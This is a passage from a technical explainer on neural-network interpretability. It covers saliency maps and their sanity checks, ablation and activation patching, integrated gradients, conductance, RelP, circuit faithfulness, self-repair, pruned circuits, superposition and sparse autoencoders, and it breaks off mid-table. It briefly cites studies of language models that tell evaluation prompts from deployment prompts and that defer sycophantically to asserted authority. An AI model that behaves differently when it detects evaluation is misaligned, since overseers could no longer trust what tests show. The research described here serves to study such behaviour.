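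Many practical questions are about inputs rather than hidden units. Sundararajan and colleagues trained a network to predict what type of answer a question calls for, and used integrated gradients to find that the word "charles" triggered a prediction of a yes-or-no answer. In a chemistry network, they noticed that atoms with different neighbours got identical attribution scores, which led them to a flaw in the network's design.

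Researchers also apply input attribution to language models. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) had Microsoft's Phi-3 models label prompts as "Evaluation" or "Deployment", then applied integrated gradients to the logit difference between the two labels to find which tokens pushed the answer toward each label. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) studies prompts in which a supposed authority asserts an answer. It divides the sum of the positive attribution scores for tokens about the authority by the sum for those tokens and the question's content combined. A result of 0.5 means that the authority and the question contribute equally.

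Input attribution is usually fast. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) timed 13 methods on image networks in *Does Explainability Transfer?* Grad-CAM took 27 milliseconds per image, a plain gradient 32 and integrated gradients 480. Occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and runs the network for each, took 11 seconds. Computing gradients for a hidden layer takes no longer than for pixels, since the calculation passes through that layer on its way to the input. The extra work in the hidden-unit method is describing the units.

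*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) points out that occlusion needs no internal gradients. A researcher can therefore mask a word and measure the change in the probability of the answer even when the model's weights are secret and its hidden units can't be studied.

However, a saliency map still needs interpretation, even though it comes without a description. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows saliency maps for three people whom a network had placed in different age groups. All three maps highlight the eyes. The viewer has to guess whether the network used wrinkles, eyebrows or the size of the irises, and can't use the map to correct a wrong guess.

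### Saliency maps from random networks

A saliency map can look convincing without depending on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced two tests for this dependence. In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change a great deal in both tests.

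Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the tests. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients at each ReLU on the way back to the pixels. In the first test, the maps from the two failed methods hardly changed even when all the weights were random. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no trained network.

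When the network had random weights, the signs of the integrated gradients scores no longer matched the original ones, but the map still showed the outline of a bird. The method multiplies gradients by the input, so the shape of the input shows through whatever the gradients are. Someone who looked only at the map could mistake it for a real explanation.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) complicates the earlier verdict on guided backpropagation. It found that the outcome of the weight test depends on the images and the task. When images contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps for the trained network differed visibly from those for a random network. A photograph with one central object may be a poor test, because the maps for both networks can highlight that object.

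*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls passing these checks necessary but not sufficient. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) proposes a method despite its failure on such a check. The method's scores kept almost exactly the same ranking after the last three layers of VGG16 were given random weights, though a measure of visual similarity detected a change. Those layers decide the class, so such a result is a reason to doubt that the map explains the choice of class.

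A method's results on one network are also a poor guide to its results on another. Nishankar and colleagues ranked methods by how often the highest-scoring pixel fell inside a box around the object, and compared the rankings across eight networks. The average correlation was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Grad-CAM's highest-scoring pixel fell inside the box on 98% of images with ResNet-50 but on 55% with EfficientViT-B2, a transformer whose attention takes less computation than the standard form. A random pixel would fall inside about 60% of the time. When they measured the share of the total score that fell within the object's exact outline, no method exceeded 60% on any network. A network may legitimately use the background, so these figures measure agreement with the object's position, not faithfulness to the network. The study did include a standard faithfulness measure,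 but the measure didn't distinguish between the 13 methods.

Researchers disagree about whether a vector of zeros is a good baseline for language models. Sundararajan and colleagues considered it a good one, though they conceded that it isn't valid text. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) argues that integrated gradients performs poorly on large language models because the line from zero passes through inputs unlike any real text, where gradients are large and dominate the average. In its example, early tokens got most of the credit and hid the decisive word, "Columbia". This is a reason to confirm scores such as those for sycophancy by changing the words themselves.

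Explanations based on hidden units, like those based on input attribution, can look plausible even when the network is random. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases of this involving learned features and circuits as well as saliency maps. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to social situations in a dead salmon. The paper's basic remedy for both approaches is to run the same analysis on a network with random weights and see how much of the finding remains.

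### Attributing a unit's activation to the input

Input attribution can also help to describe a hidden unit, as in the pictures of the sports car's hard top. In the two-neuron network at (2, 1), the activation of h1 is 1, of which x1 contributes 2 and x2 contributes −1. The opposite signs suggest a comparison. For h2 the contributions are 4 and 1, which suggest overall brightness. Multiplying these by the neurons' outgoing weights, 4 and 0.1, splits the original attribution into two parts:

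| Path | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through h1 | 8 | −4 | 4 |
| Through h2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 8.4 | −3.9 | 4.5 |

Ordinary input attribution gives only the bottom row. The rows above it show which unit used each pixel and how much of the output went through that unit.

Achtibat and colleagues do this for image networks with concept relevance propagation. The method passes the class score back through the network, dividing it at each layer among the units that contributed to it. At a chosen layer, it blocks every channel except one, which yields a separate saliency map for that channel. An ordinary map for a photograph of a northern flicker, a spotted woodpecker, highlighted mainly the head. The separate maps assigned a "red spot" channel and a "black eyes" channel to the head, and two "dots" channels to the body. The dotted texture contributed most.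 The researchers named the channels by interpreting example images, so the names could be wrong.

The same approach works outside photography. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies it to a network that takes DNA sequences as input, to find which bases influence the output for each cell type through a given unit.

In language models, input attribution can distinguish the token on which a unit is active from the token that caused the activation. *DePass* (2025) examined a learned feature, described as "climate change and its associated impacts", that was active on "change" and "environmental". Most of that activation came from the earlier word "climate". Such distant causes are common. *ADAG*, which uses input attributions when it describes neurons, traced the activations of 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The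 eight preceding tokens accounted well for a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. A description based only on the words next to the active token can therefore miss the cause of the activation.

### Matching the method to the question

The choice depends on whether the answer should name parts of the input or steps inside the network:

| Question | Method |
|---|---|
| Which words or image regions affected this output? | Input attribution |
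| Did an irrelevant word sway the answer? | Input attribution, then removing or replacing the word |
| What did the network detect in the highlighted region? | Influence scores for hidden units, with each top unit attributed to the input |
| What does the network rely on for a whole class? | Influence scores for hidden units, averaged over the class |
| Do two networks with the same outputs work in the same way? | Comparison of their hidden units |

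## Measuring how much a unit influences the behaviour

The direct way to measure a unit's influence is to run the network on an input, overwrite the unit's activation, recompute the later layers, and measure how much the quantity of interest changes. This change defines the unit's effect. Most scores that take less compute are estimates of it, and they can be badly wrong.

### Ablation and patching

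With z_j for the activation of unit j and f for the quantity of interest, the effect of an intervention is:

effect of unit j = f(x) − f(x, with z_j set to c)

The common interventions differ only in the replacement value c. Zero ablation sets it to 0. Mean ablation uses the unit's average activation over a dataset. Patching uses the unit's activation on a second input, such as "The parent" when the original is "The parents".

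Each method compares the actual activation with a different alternative, so the results differ. Take the network y = 4h1 + 0.1h2 again, and suppose the dataset consists of two images, (2, 1) and (1, 2). On (2, 1) the activations are h1 = 1 and h2 = 5, and on (1, 2) they are h1 = 0 and h2 = 4. These are the effects on (2, 1):

| Unit | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Patching from (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
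| h1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| h2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

The brightness neuron, h2, has nearly the same activation on both images. Zero ablation removes all of it, while the other methods remove only the part that varies. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes this as an advantage of mean ablation and patching, because they can isolate one language task and leave generic grammar processing intact.

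Zero ablation of h2 also puts this network in a state that no input can produce, with h1 at 1 and h2 at 0. Without ablation, h2 is 0 only when both pixels are black, and then h1 is 0 too. In a deep network, later layers don't normally receive such a combination, so the output may change for reasons unrelated to the unit's normal role. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, since an activation of zero has no special meaning.

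A unit's mean activation can also be a value that the unit never takes. In the film-review network, the unit that detects "not" is always −1 or 1, but its mean over a balanced set of reviews is 0. Patching always inserts a value that the unit takes on some input, so it tends to keep the network closer to its normal states, but it can still combine activations that never occur together.

A unit's measured effect also depends on the direction of patching. A researcher can run the original sentence and insert an activation from the altered one to see whether this breaks the behaviour, or run the altered sentence and insert an activation from the original to see whether this restores it. Suppose two units, h1 and h2, are both 1 on the original sentence and 0 on the altered one. If the output is min(h1 + h2, 1), either unit is enough, so setting h1 to 0 in the original run has no effect, but setting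 it to 1 in the altered run raises the output from 0 to 1. If the output is h1 × h2, both units are needed, so setting h1 to 0 in the original run lowers the output from 1 to 0, but setting it to 1 in the altered run has no effect.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the method used to alter the input can also change which parts of a model look important. Two common methods are replacing tokens with other tokens and adding random noise to the tokens' vectors. The paper recommends replacing tokens, and presents tentative evidence that some ways of corrupting the input make a model behave abnormally.

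Patching misses anything the two prompts have in common. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), give an example from Python code. The model has to complete the code with ".add" if a variable is a set and "+=" if it is a string. The two prompts in each pair use the same variable name and differ only in the variable's type, so patching between them misses the part of the model that carries the name to the end of the prompt. Mean ablation over a broad dataset detects that part because it removes information about the name as well as the type.

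### Gradients and integrated gradients

Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, and each has a separate activation at every token. Intervening on them one at a time takes at least one run of the model per neuron, whereas a single backward pass gives the gradients for all of them. Multiplying a gradient by the change in activation gives an estimate of the intervention's effect:

(z_j − c) × ∂f/∂z_j

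The estimate is called activation times gradient when c is 0, and attribution patching when c comes from a second input. It is exact if the graph of f against z_j is a straight line between c and the actual activation.

Like the gradient scores for inputs, it fails when the output has levelled off. With y = min(h, 1) at h = 2, activation times gradient is 0, although setting h to 0 lowers the output by 1. Integrated gradients solves this for hidden units as it does for inputs:

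IG_j = (z_j − c) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂z_j dα, with the gradient taken at c + α(z_j − c)

The average gradient between 0 and 2 is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the same as for ablation.

*How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) points out that activation times gradient can also be too high. Suppose y = ReLU(h − 1) and h = 1.1. The output is only 0.1, but the gradient is 1, so the score is 1.1.

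| Score | y = min(h, 1) at h = 2 | y = ReLU(h − 1) at h = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation to 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Gradient | 0 | 1 |
| Activation times gradient | 0 | 1.1 |
| Integrated gradients from 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Integrated gradients always matches ablation when only one unit moves, because adding up a function's gradient over an interval gives the function's total change. But this saves no time, since each unit would need several backward passes of its own. Moving all the units of a layer together saves time because they share the backward passes. The scores then divide the layer's joint effect among its units, so a unit's score may differ from the effect of ablating it alone. For example, if y = min(h1 + h2, 1) and both units are at 1, ablating either unit changes nothing, but each gets a score of 0.5.

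### Conductance

Moving a layer's activations in a straight line may take them through states that no input produces. Dhamdhere and colleagues instead move the input in a straight line from a baseline x′ to x, and let the activations follow. The conductance of a unit is the part of the inputs' integrated gradients that flows through it:

Cond_j = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂z_j) × (∂z_j/∂x_i) dα

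The sum runs over all inputs i. Dhamdhere and colleagues found this slow to compute and limited one of their experiments to 100 images. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, then proved that it equals a simpler formula:

1. Along the straight line, input i is x′_i + α(x_i − x′_i). The factor x_i − x′_i is therefore its rate of change, dx_i/dα.
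2. Substituting this and moving the sum inside the integral gives Cond_j = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂z_j) × [Σ_i (∂z_j/∂x_i) × (dx_i/dα)] dα.
3. By the chain rule, the expression in square brackets is dz_j/dα, the rate at which the unit's activation changes along the line.

The result is:

Cond_j = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂z_j) × (dz_j/dα) dα

This is integrated gradients at the hidden layer, taken along the path the activations follow, which is usually curved. Computing it involves running the network at a series of points on the line, multiplying the gradient at each point by the unit's change since the previous point, and adding up the products.

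Conductance has the summation property, because adding the formula over all units in a layer gives the integral of df/dα, which is f(x) − f(x′). This assumes that the input affects the output only through that layer. The neurons of a single MLP block in a transformer don't meet this condition, because the residual stream carries information around them.

Arora and colleagues note that circuit researchers often use a slightly different formula, which averages the gradient over the line and multiplies it by the unit's total change. The two formulas agree if the unit changes at a steady rate. Suppose instead that the unit's value z stays at 0 for the first half of the line and rises steadily to 1 in the second half, and that the output is min(z, 0.5). The conductance is 0.5, which matches the rise in the output. But the gradient is 1 for three quarters of the line and 0 for the rest, so the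 other formula gives 0.75.

### The dispute over the summation property

The 2018 influence measure is an average gradient, so its scores don't generally add up to the change in output. Dhamdhere and colleagues regard this as a defect. They give the example of a network with one input x, one hidden unit z = −x, and output y = z. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the output is −1. The hidden unit's influence is +1, because y rises with z, while its conductance is −1. Dhamdhere and colleagues call it "highly undesirable" that the influence score of the only unit in the layer has the opposite sign from the output. They add that wrong signs also occur in real networks, including one they studied that classifies reviews.

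Leino and colleagues reply that the objection is circular because it relies on its own conclusion, that scores must add up. They distinguish attribution (how much of the output is credited to a unit) from influence (how sensitive the output is to that unit).

Leino and colleagues also argue that even measures of credit don't always have the summation property. Game theorists use power indices to measure how much each voter in a committee affects the result. They say Philip Straffin compared an index that has the property with one that lacks it, and proved that which one is right depends on how statistically independent the voters are.

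The Shapley value, which earlier divided credit among inputs, does add up. For neurons, one starts with the whole layer ablated and switches the units back on:

Shapley value of unit j = the average, over all orders, of f(units before j, and j) − f(units before j)

With y = min(h1 + h2, 1) and both units at 1, whichever unit comes first in the order gets a credit of 1 and the other gets 0, so each unit's average over the two orders is 0.5. Even 20 units have more than two quintillion orders, so for a real layer one has to estimate the average from a random sample of them. Most of the partial ablations will also put the layer in a state that no input produces.

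Both scores in the one-unit example are correct. Raising z slightly would raise the output, so its sensitivity is positive. The unit's actual activation lowered the output from 0 to −1, so its contribution is negative. Leino and colleagues are right that the scores from their measure needn't add up, but this limits the measure's uses. It can rank an inactive unit high, so it is a poor guide to what produced a particular output. They suspect the two kinds of score have complementary uses.

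Experiments by Dhamdhere and colleagues support using conductance to find which units produced an output. They removed channels from Inception, an image classifier, highest-scoring first. When they ranked channels by conductance, removing 3.7 on average was enough to change the predicted class, and only 3 of 100 images needed more than ten removed. When they ranked channels by influence, removing the top ten changed the prediction on only 5 images.

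In another test, they trained simple classifiers to tell five classes apart using only the highest-scoring channels. These are the average accuracies over four sets of classes:

| Score used to choose channels | 5 channels | 20 channels |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 47% | 60% |
| Influence | 49% | 73% |
| Activation times gradient | 57% | 84% |
| Conductance | 69% | 88% |

However, these experiments test only one setting of the influence measure. Dhamdhere and colleagues averaged the gradient over the line from the baseline to the image. Leino and colleagues' framework also allows averaging over real images of a class, which is how they chose neurons in VGG16.

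The advantage of conductance over activation times gradient is less certain. Dhamdhere and colleagues compared each score with the effect of ablating single channels. The correlation was 0.92 for activation times gradient, 0.79 for conductance, 0.49 for influence and 0.07 for activation. They attribute the high correlation for activation times gradient to the test, because ablating one channel at a time is much like taking a gradient.

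Shrikumar and colleagues removed many neurons at once in a network that recognises handwritten digits. They took the 10% of neurons in a layer whose activations differed most from those on a black image, and set them to their black-image values. They then compared the change in output with the sum of the neurons' scores. In the second convolutional layer, the average error was 255.5 for conductance and 255.3 for the gradient times the change in activation. DeepLIFT, which replaces gradients with its own rules for passing credit back through each layer, had an error of 145.7. It took 15 seconds, compared with 564 for conductance with ten steps. The summation property guarantees that the scores for a whole layer add up to the correct total, but the scores for part of a layer can still be wrong. Shrikumar and colleagues still advise against relying on the simple gradient estimate, since it fails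 when an output has levelled off.

### RelP

*RelP* (2025), short for relevance patching, also uses its own rules for passing credit back, and it needs only one backward pass. The network runs forward as usual. On the way back, some quantities that really depend on the input count as constants, which researchers call freezing them. Arora and colleagues use these rules for Llama models:

| Operation | What it does | How the backward pass treats it |
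|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Divides a vector by its typical size | As division by a constant |
| SiLU, the nonlinear function in the MLP block | Multiplies x by s(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) | As multiplication by a constant |
| Attention | Adds up information from several tokens, using weights | As a sum with constant weights |
| Product in the MLP block | Multiplies two lists element by element | With the ordinary gradient, halved |

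The score is (z_j − c) × ∂f_R/∂z_j, where the subscript R marks a gradient computed with these rules.

The rules make the scores add up to the output. At x = 1, SiLU outputs 0.73, but its ordinary gradient is 0.93, so activation times gradient is too high. Freezing the sigmoid factor s(x) at 0.73 makes the gradient 0.73, so the score equals the output. For the product 3 × 2 = 6, multiplying each factor by its gradient gives 6 twice, for a total of 12. Halving the gradients gives each factor a score of 3, for a total of 6. Arora and colleagues prove that with these rules and a baseline of zero, the total score stays the same from layer to layer.

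Because RelP freezes the attention weights, it misses any influence a unit has by changing which tokens the model attends to. Arora and colleagues therefore use RelP only to choose units, and test their choice by ablation in the original model. On subject-verb agreement, around 200 neurons chosen by RelP reproduced nearly all of the behaviour. Integrated gradients, with ten backward passes, generally did worse.

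RelP also depends on the direction of patching. Arora and colleagues take the gradient on the original prompt, which estimates what would break the behaviour. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) takes the gradient on the altered prompt, which estimates what would restore it.

### Faithfulness and circuit completeness

Scores for individual units don't show whether a set of high-scoring units can produce the behaviour. To test a circuit C, Arora and colleagues ablate everything else, then ablate only the circuit, and compare the results with the full model:

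faithfulness = [f(C) − f(none)] / [f(all) − f(none)]

circuit completeness = [f(rest) − f(none)] / [f(all) − f(none)]

| Symbol | Average quantity of interest when the model keeps |
|---|---|
| f(all) | every unit |
| f(none) | no units, with all of them ablated |
| f(C) | only the circuit |
| f(rest) | everything except the circuit |

Suppose the full model's logit difference is 5, and ablating every unit reduces it to 1. If the circuit alone gives 4.6, its faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9. If the model without the circuit gives 1.2, the circuit completeness is 0.2/4 = 0.05. An ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a circuit completeness of 0. Circuit completeness is unrelated to the completeness axiom, which is another name for the summation property.

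Each fraction uses two averages, so errors on individual prompts can cancel out. Suppose the full model gives a logit difference of 4 on every prompt, and ablating everything gives 0. A circuit that gives 8 on half the prompts and 0 on the others has a perfect faithfulness of 1, though it differs from the full model by 4 on every prompt.

Faithfulness also depends on the size of the circuit, so Arora and colleagues used a benchmark that averages how far faithfulness is from 1 over many circuit sizes. Its circuits consist of whole attention heads and MLP blocks. In Llama 3.1, randomly selected components had an average error of 0.74, compared with 0.08 for both RelP and ordinary attribution patching. RelP's advantage over simpler gradients may therefore be greater for individual neurons than for large components.

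### Direct effects, total effects and backup units

A unit in a transformer affects the output directly through what it adds to the residual stream, and indirectly by changing later units. Suppose it adds 2 to a logit and also activates a later unit that subtracts 1.5 from that logit. Its direct effect is 2 and its total effect is 0.5. Ordinary ablation measures the total effect because the later layers recompute their activations. Ablating the unit while keeping later units at their original activations measures the direct effect.

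The direct effect is better than the total effect for drawing connections between units. If a affects b and b affects c, the total effect of a on c is not zero, even without a direct connection between them. Arora and colleagues block the gradient at the MLP blocks in between, so each connection measures only the direct effect. With about 100,000 such connections, their circuits for subject-verb agreement reached more than 80% faithfulness, and this method did better than using total effects.

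A large direct effect with a small total effect can be a sign of backup units. When a researcher ablates one part of a language model, later parts may change and make up for some of the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) measures this compensation as the total change in the direct effects of later layers:

compensation = Σ over later layers of (direct effect after ablation − direct effect before)

If a layer adds 3 to a logit, but ablating it makes later layers add 2 more, the logit falls by only 1. Ablation alone therefore makes the layer seem to matter a third as much as it normally does. *The Hydra Effect* computes both the direct and compensatory effects of ablating each layer on 1,209 factual prompts.

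Some of this compensation happens without a backup unit. Before a model computes its logits, it normalises the residual stream, which roughly means dividing the vector by its length. Suppose the stream is (5, 12), where only the first number counts towards the right answer. Its length is 13, so the normalised first number is 5/13, or 0.38. If an attention head contributed (1, 9) of that vector, removing the head leaves (4, 3). This has a length of 5, so the normalised first number becomes 4/5, or 0.8. Removing the head therefore raises the right answer's score, even though the head's contribution to the first number was positive.

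*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that zero-ablating a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, could increase the logit difference even when the head's direct effect was positive. Only the normalisation comes after such a head, so no other unit could have compensated. Across many layers, the normalisation made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, although such averages are noisy, according to the paper.

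Several controls can reveal hidden influence. Keeping the normalisation at its original scale removes the rescaling effect. Comparing the later units' direct effects before and after ablation shows which of them compensate. Ablating the unit together with its suspected backups then tests whether the behaviour breaks without them.

Backup units also let several circuits pass the same test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network in which units A and B both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all have perfect faithfulness. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between {A} and {B}, because the two units are interchangeable. Testing for completeness shows that {A} is missing something, because ablating A leaves the network's output intact. Another solution is to set A to 1 when the input is 0. The network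 then outputs 1, but the circuit {B} still predicts 0.

### Influential-looking units in random networks

Some units will always rank highest, even in a network that has learned nothing. Testing many units also makes chance findings likely. If no MLP neuron in Llama 3.1 8B had any effect on a behaviour, testing each one separately with a 5% false-positive rate would still pick out about 23,000 of them. Correcting for the number of tests and checking the selected units on new inputs both guard against these false positives.

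*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with random networks into a significance test. The researcher chooses a number T that measures how good an explanation is, such as the correlation between influence scores and the effects of real interventions. The next step is to run the whole analysis on the trained network and on B copies with random weights. The p-value is:

p = (1 + number of random copies with T at least as high as in the trained network) / (B + 1)

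With 20 copies, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 are enough to test at the 5% level.

The paper compares probes, which are small classifiers trained to read some property from a network's activations, on BERT and on 100 random copies of it. Probes on every layer of BERT did better than guessing at telling positive film reviews from negative ones, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did. A random network still gives different words different activations, and a probe can learn from those. Because probes measure what activations contain rather than what they cause, these results don't give a false-positive rate for influence scores. However, the paper cites exhaustive searches of toy networks that found many incompatible circuits, including some in random networks.

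The choice of T needs care when testing circuits, because a random network usually scores the right answer about the same as the wrong ones. f(all) and f(none) are then nearly equal, so computing faithfulness means dividing by almost zero. One alternative is to randomise a single block. Another is to compare the circuit with random sets of the same number of units in the trained network, which tests whether the ranking is better than chance but not whether the network has a mechanism for the task.

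### Pruned circuits with the wrong mechanism

A circuit can score well on faithfulness and completeness and still misrepresent how the network works. The risk is greatest when a search has selected the circuit for its score. Suppose three units contribute 4, 1 and −4 to a logit difference of 1, and ablating a unit reduces its contribution to 0. The circuit that contains only the unit contributing 1 has a faithfulness of 1. Ablating that circuit leaves 4 − 4 = 0, which is the best possible score for circuit completeness. Yet the circuit omits the two most influential units, because their effects cancel. Ablating random subsets of the units outside the circuit would reveal the problem, since ablating only the unit that contributes −4 would raise the logit difference to 5.

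Gao and colleagues ran a search of this kind on small transformers trained on Python code with most weights forced to zero, which leaves each neuron with few connections. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, they gave every unit a switch. They trained the switches to reduce both the error on the task and the number of units left on, keeping switched-off units at their mean activation. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Ablating the circuits severely damaged performance on the tasks, which shows that the circuits matter but not that they work the same way inside the full model.

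A replication with models trained on simple stories showed that pruning can find a circuit for a task the model never learned. In one task the model had to choose "he" or "she" to match a name, and a circuit of around 10 units was enough. The replication then changed the right answers to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit for this nonsense task, with about 30 units and more than 95% accuracy.

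Some units also changed roles. One unit distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the original. An attention head that originally focused on the name attended equally to every token after pruning. The circuit still worked because the remaining units were strongly active on names and barely active on other words.

The most serious failures appeared on new inputs. In one task, the model had to choose the pronoun for the first of two people named in a sentence. During pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. When both people had the same gender, the full model was right about 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong. Searches from different random starting points produced circuits that behaved very differently on these sentences.

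Normalisation was part of the problem, because pruning shrinks the residual stream and the final normalisation then magnifies whatever the remaining units contribute. Keeping the normalisation at its original scale led to much larger circuits, which generalised better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one.

The replication mostly used zero ablation, which gave smaller circuits than the mean ablation in the original work, so it doesn't show that Gao and colleagues' own circuits have these faults. Its criticism applies to the pruning rather than to training with sparse weights. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test. In early experiments, they replaced supposedly irrelevant activations with values from other randomly chosen inputs, and this test was much harder to pass.

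Gao and colleagues also have better evidence for one of their circuits, which determines whether a Python list should end with one closing bracket or two. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. If the unpruned model works this way, a very long list should dilute the signal, and an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should add to it. In tests, the unpruned model closed long nested lists with too few brackets, and an unmatched bracket in a comment made it close a simple list with too many.

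## Choosing neurons, learned features or groups of units

An influence score ranks only the units that the researcher decides to score. If one of those units has several unrelated roles, no short description will fit it. If the behaviour depends on thousands of units, there will be too many descriptions for anyone to read. Neurons have long been known for both problems, so many researchers who study language models switched to learned features. Several results from 2026 suggest that neurons are easier to work with than their reputation implies.

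### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages to a web server) and Korean text. If such a neuron is influential, we still don't know which of its roles mattered.

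*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) suggests that the cause is a shortage of neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more properties of its input than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in activation space. Two neurons allow only two perpendicular directions, so any extra directions have to overlap. One active property then makes others look partly active, which is called interference.

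In one experiment, researchers trained small networks to compress five properties into two numbers and then recover them. When the properties were active most of the time, the networks stored only the two most important. When the properties were rarely active, the networks stored more than two, even though the stored properties interfered with one another.

A pentagon shows why rarity matters. Suppose the five directions point to its corners, 72 degrees apart. To read a property, the network multiplies the two activations by the two coordinates of the property's direction, adds the products, subtracts 0.31 and applies ReLU:

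| Active properties | Readings for properties 1 to 5 before subtraction | Final readings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

The network detects the right property when only one is active, but when properties 1 and 3 are active together, it misses both and wrongly detects property 2. Superposition therefore works only if such combinations are rare. It also makes both neurons polysemantic, because nearly every property involves both.

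However, a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model that has a single on-off neuron and must predict one of four equally common tokens, A, B, C or D. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model gives A a probability of 1 when the neuron is on, and gives B, C and D a probability of ⅓ each when it is off, so its loss is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always gives two tokens a probability of ½ each, so its loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training reduces the loss, so it favours a neuron that is on for both A and B.

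*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) rejects superposition as the explanation for the best-known polysemantic neurons. Cammarata had helped find the circuit that introduced the idea, in an image classifier called InceptionV1. A car detector in that circuit seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover the car from the combination. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination.

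The essay instead proposes that a neuron starts with a narrow role and adds related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could think its triggers were unrelated. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements in network design, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the new version.

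Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons, partly because interference everywhere would create too much noise. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still regard neurons as polysemantic and favour breaking them down into learned features. The dispute matters because a description may be able to cover all of a neuron's roles if they grew out of one another, but can only list them if they share the neuron just because they rarely interfere.

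### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a list of activations as a sum of a few directions. Bricken and colleagues use this form:

x ≈ b + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i

f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · (x − b) + c_i)

Here x is the list of activations, d_i is the direction of learned feature i, and f_i(x) is the feature's activation. Training sets the directions, the weights w_i and the constants b and c_i, while the original model stays fixed. With x̂ for the reconstruction on the right-hand side of the first formula, training minimises

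‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x)

The squared error keeps the reconstruction close to the original. The penalty, a constant λ times the sum of activations, leaves only a few features active on any one input. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion lists of activations from a one-layer model with 512 neurons. The smallest autoencoder had 512 features and the largest had 131,072.

The autoencoder breaks down activations at one point in the model. A transcoder has a similar structure, but it takes an MLP block's input and predicts the block's output through a layer of sparse features, so it can replace that step of the computation.

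Both methods have problems that neurons avoid. The reconstruction is never exact, so a circuit of learned features may need an error term, which contains whatever the features fail to reconstruct and has no description. The list of features also depends on the size of the second network, because a larger one may split a feature into several narrower ones. In a related problem called absorption, a general feature is inactive in some cases it should cover because a more specific feature is active instead.

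Training also takes a lot of computation, and researchers have to repeat it for each model they study. Some features end up dead, meaning no input in the training set activates them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that fully separating the activations of the largest models may take tens to hundreds of millions of features.

A direction can also have more than one effect. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one direction that steered a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt designed the direction to do this, so the result doesn't show that ordinary learned features behave the same way, but it is a reason to test a feature at more than one strength before describing its effect.

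### Subject-verb agreement with 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with learned features on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They used an existing benchmark with four types of sentence:

| Position of the verb | Example | Correct verb |
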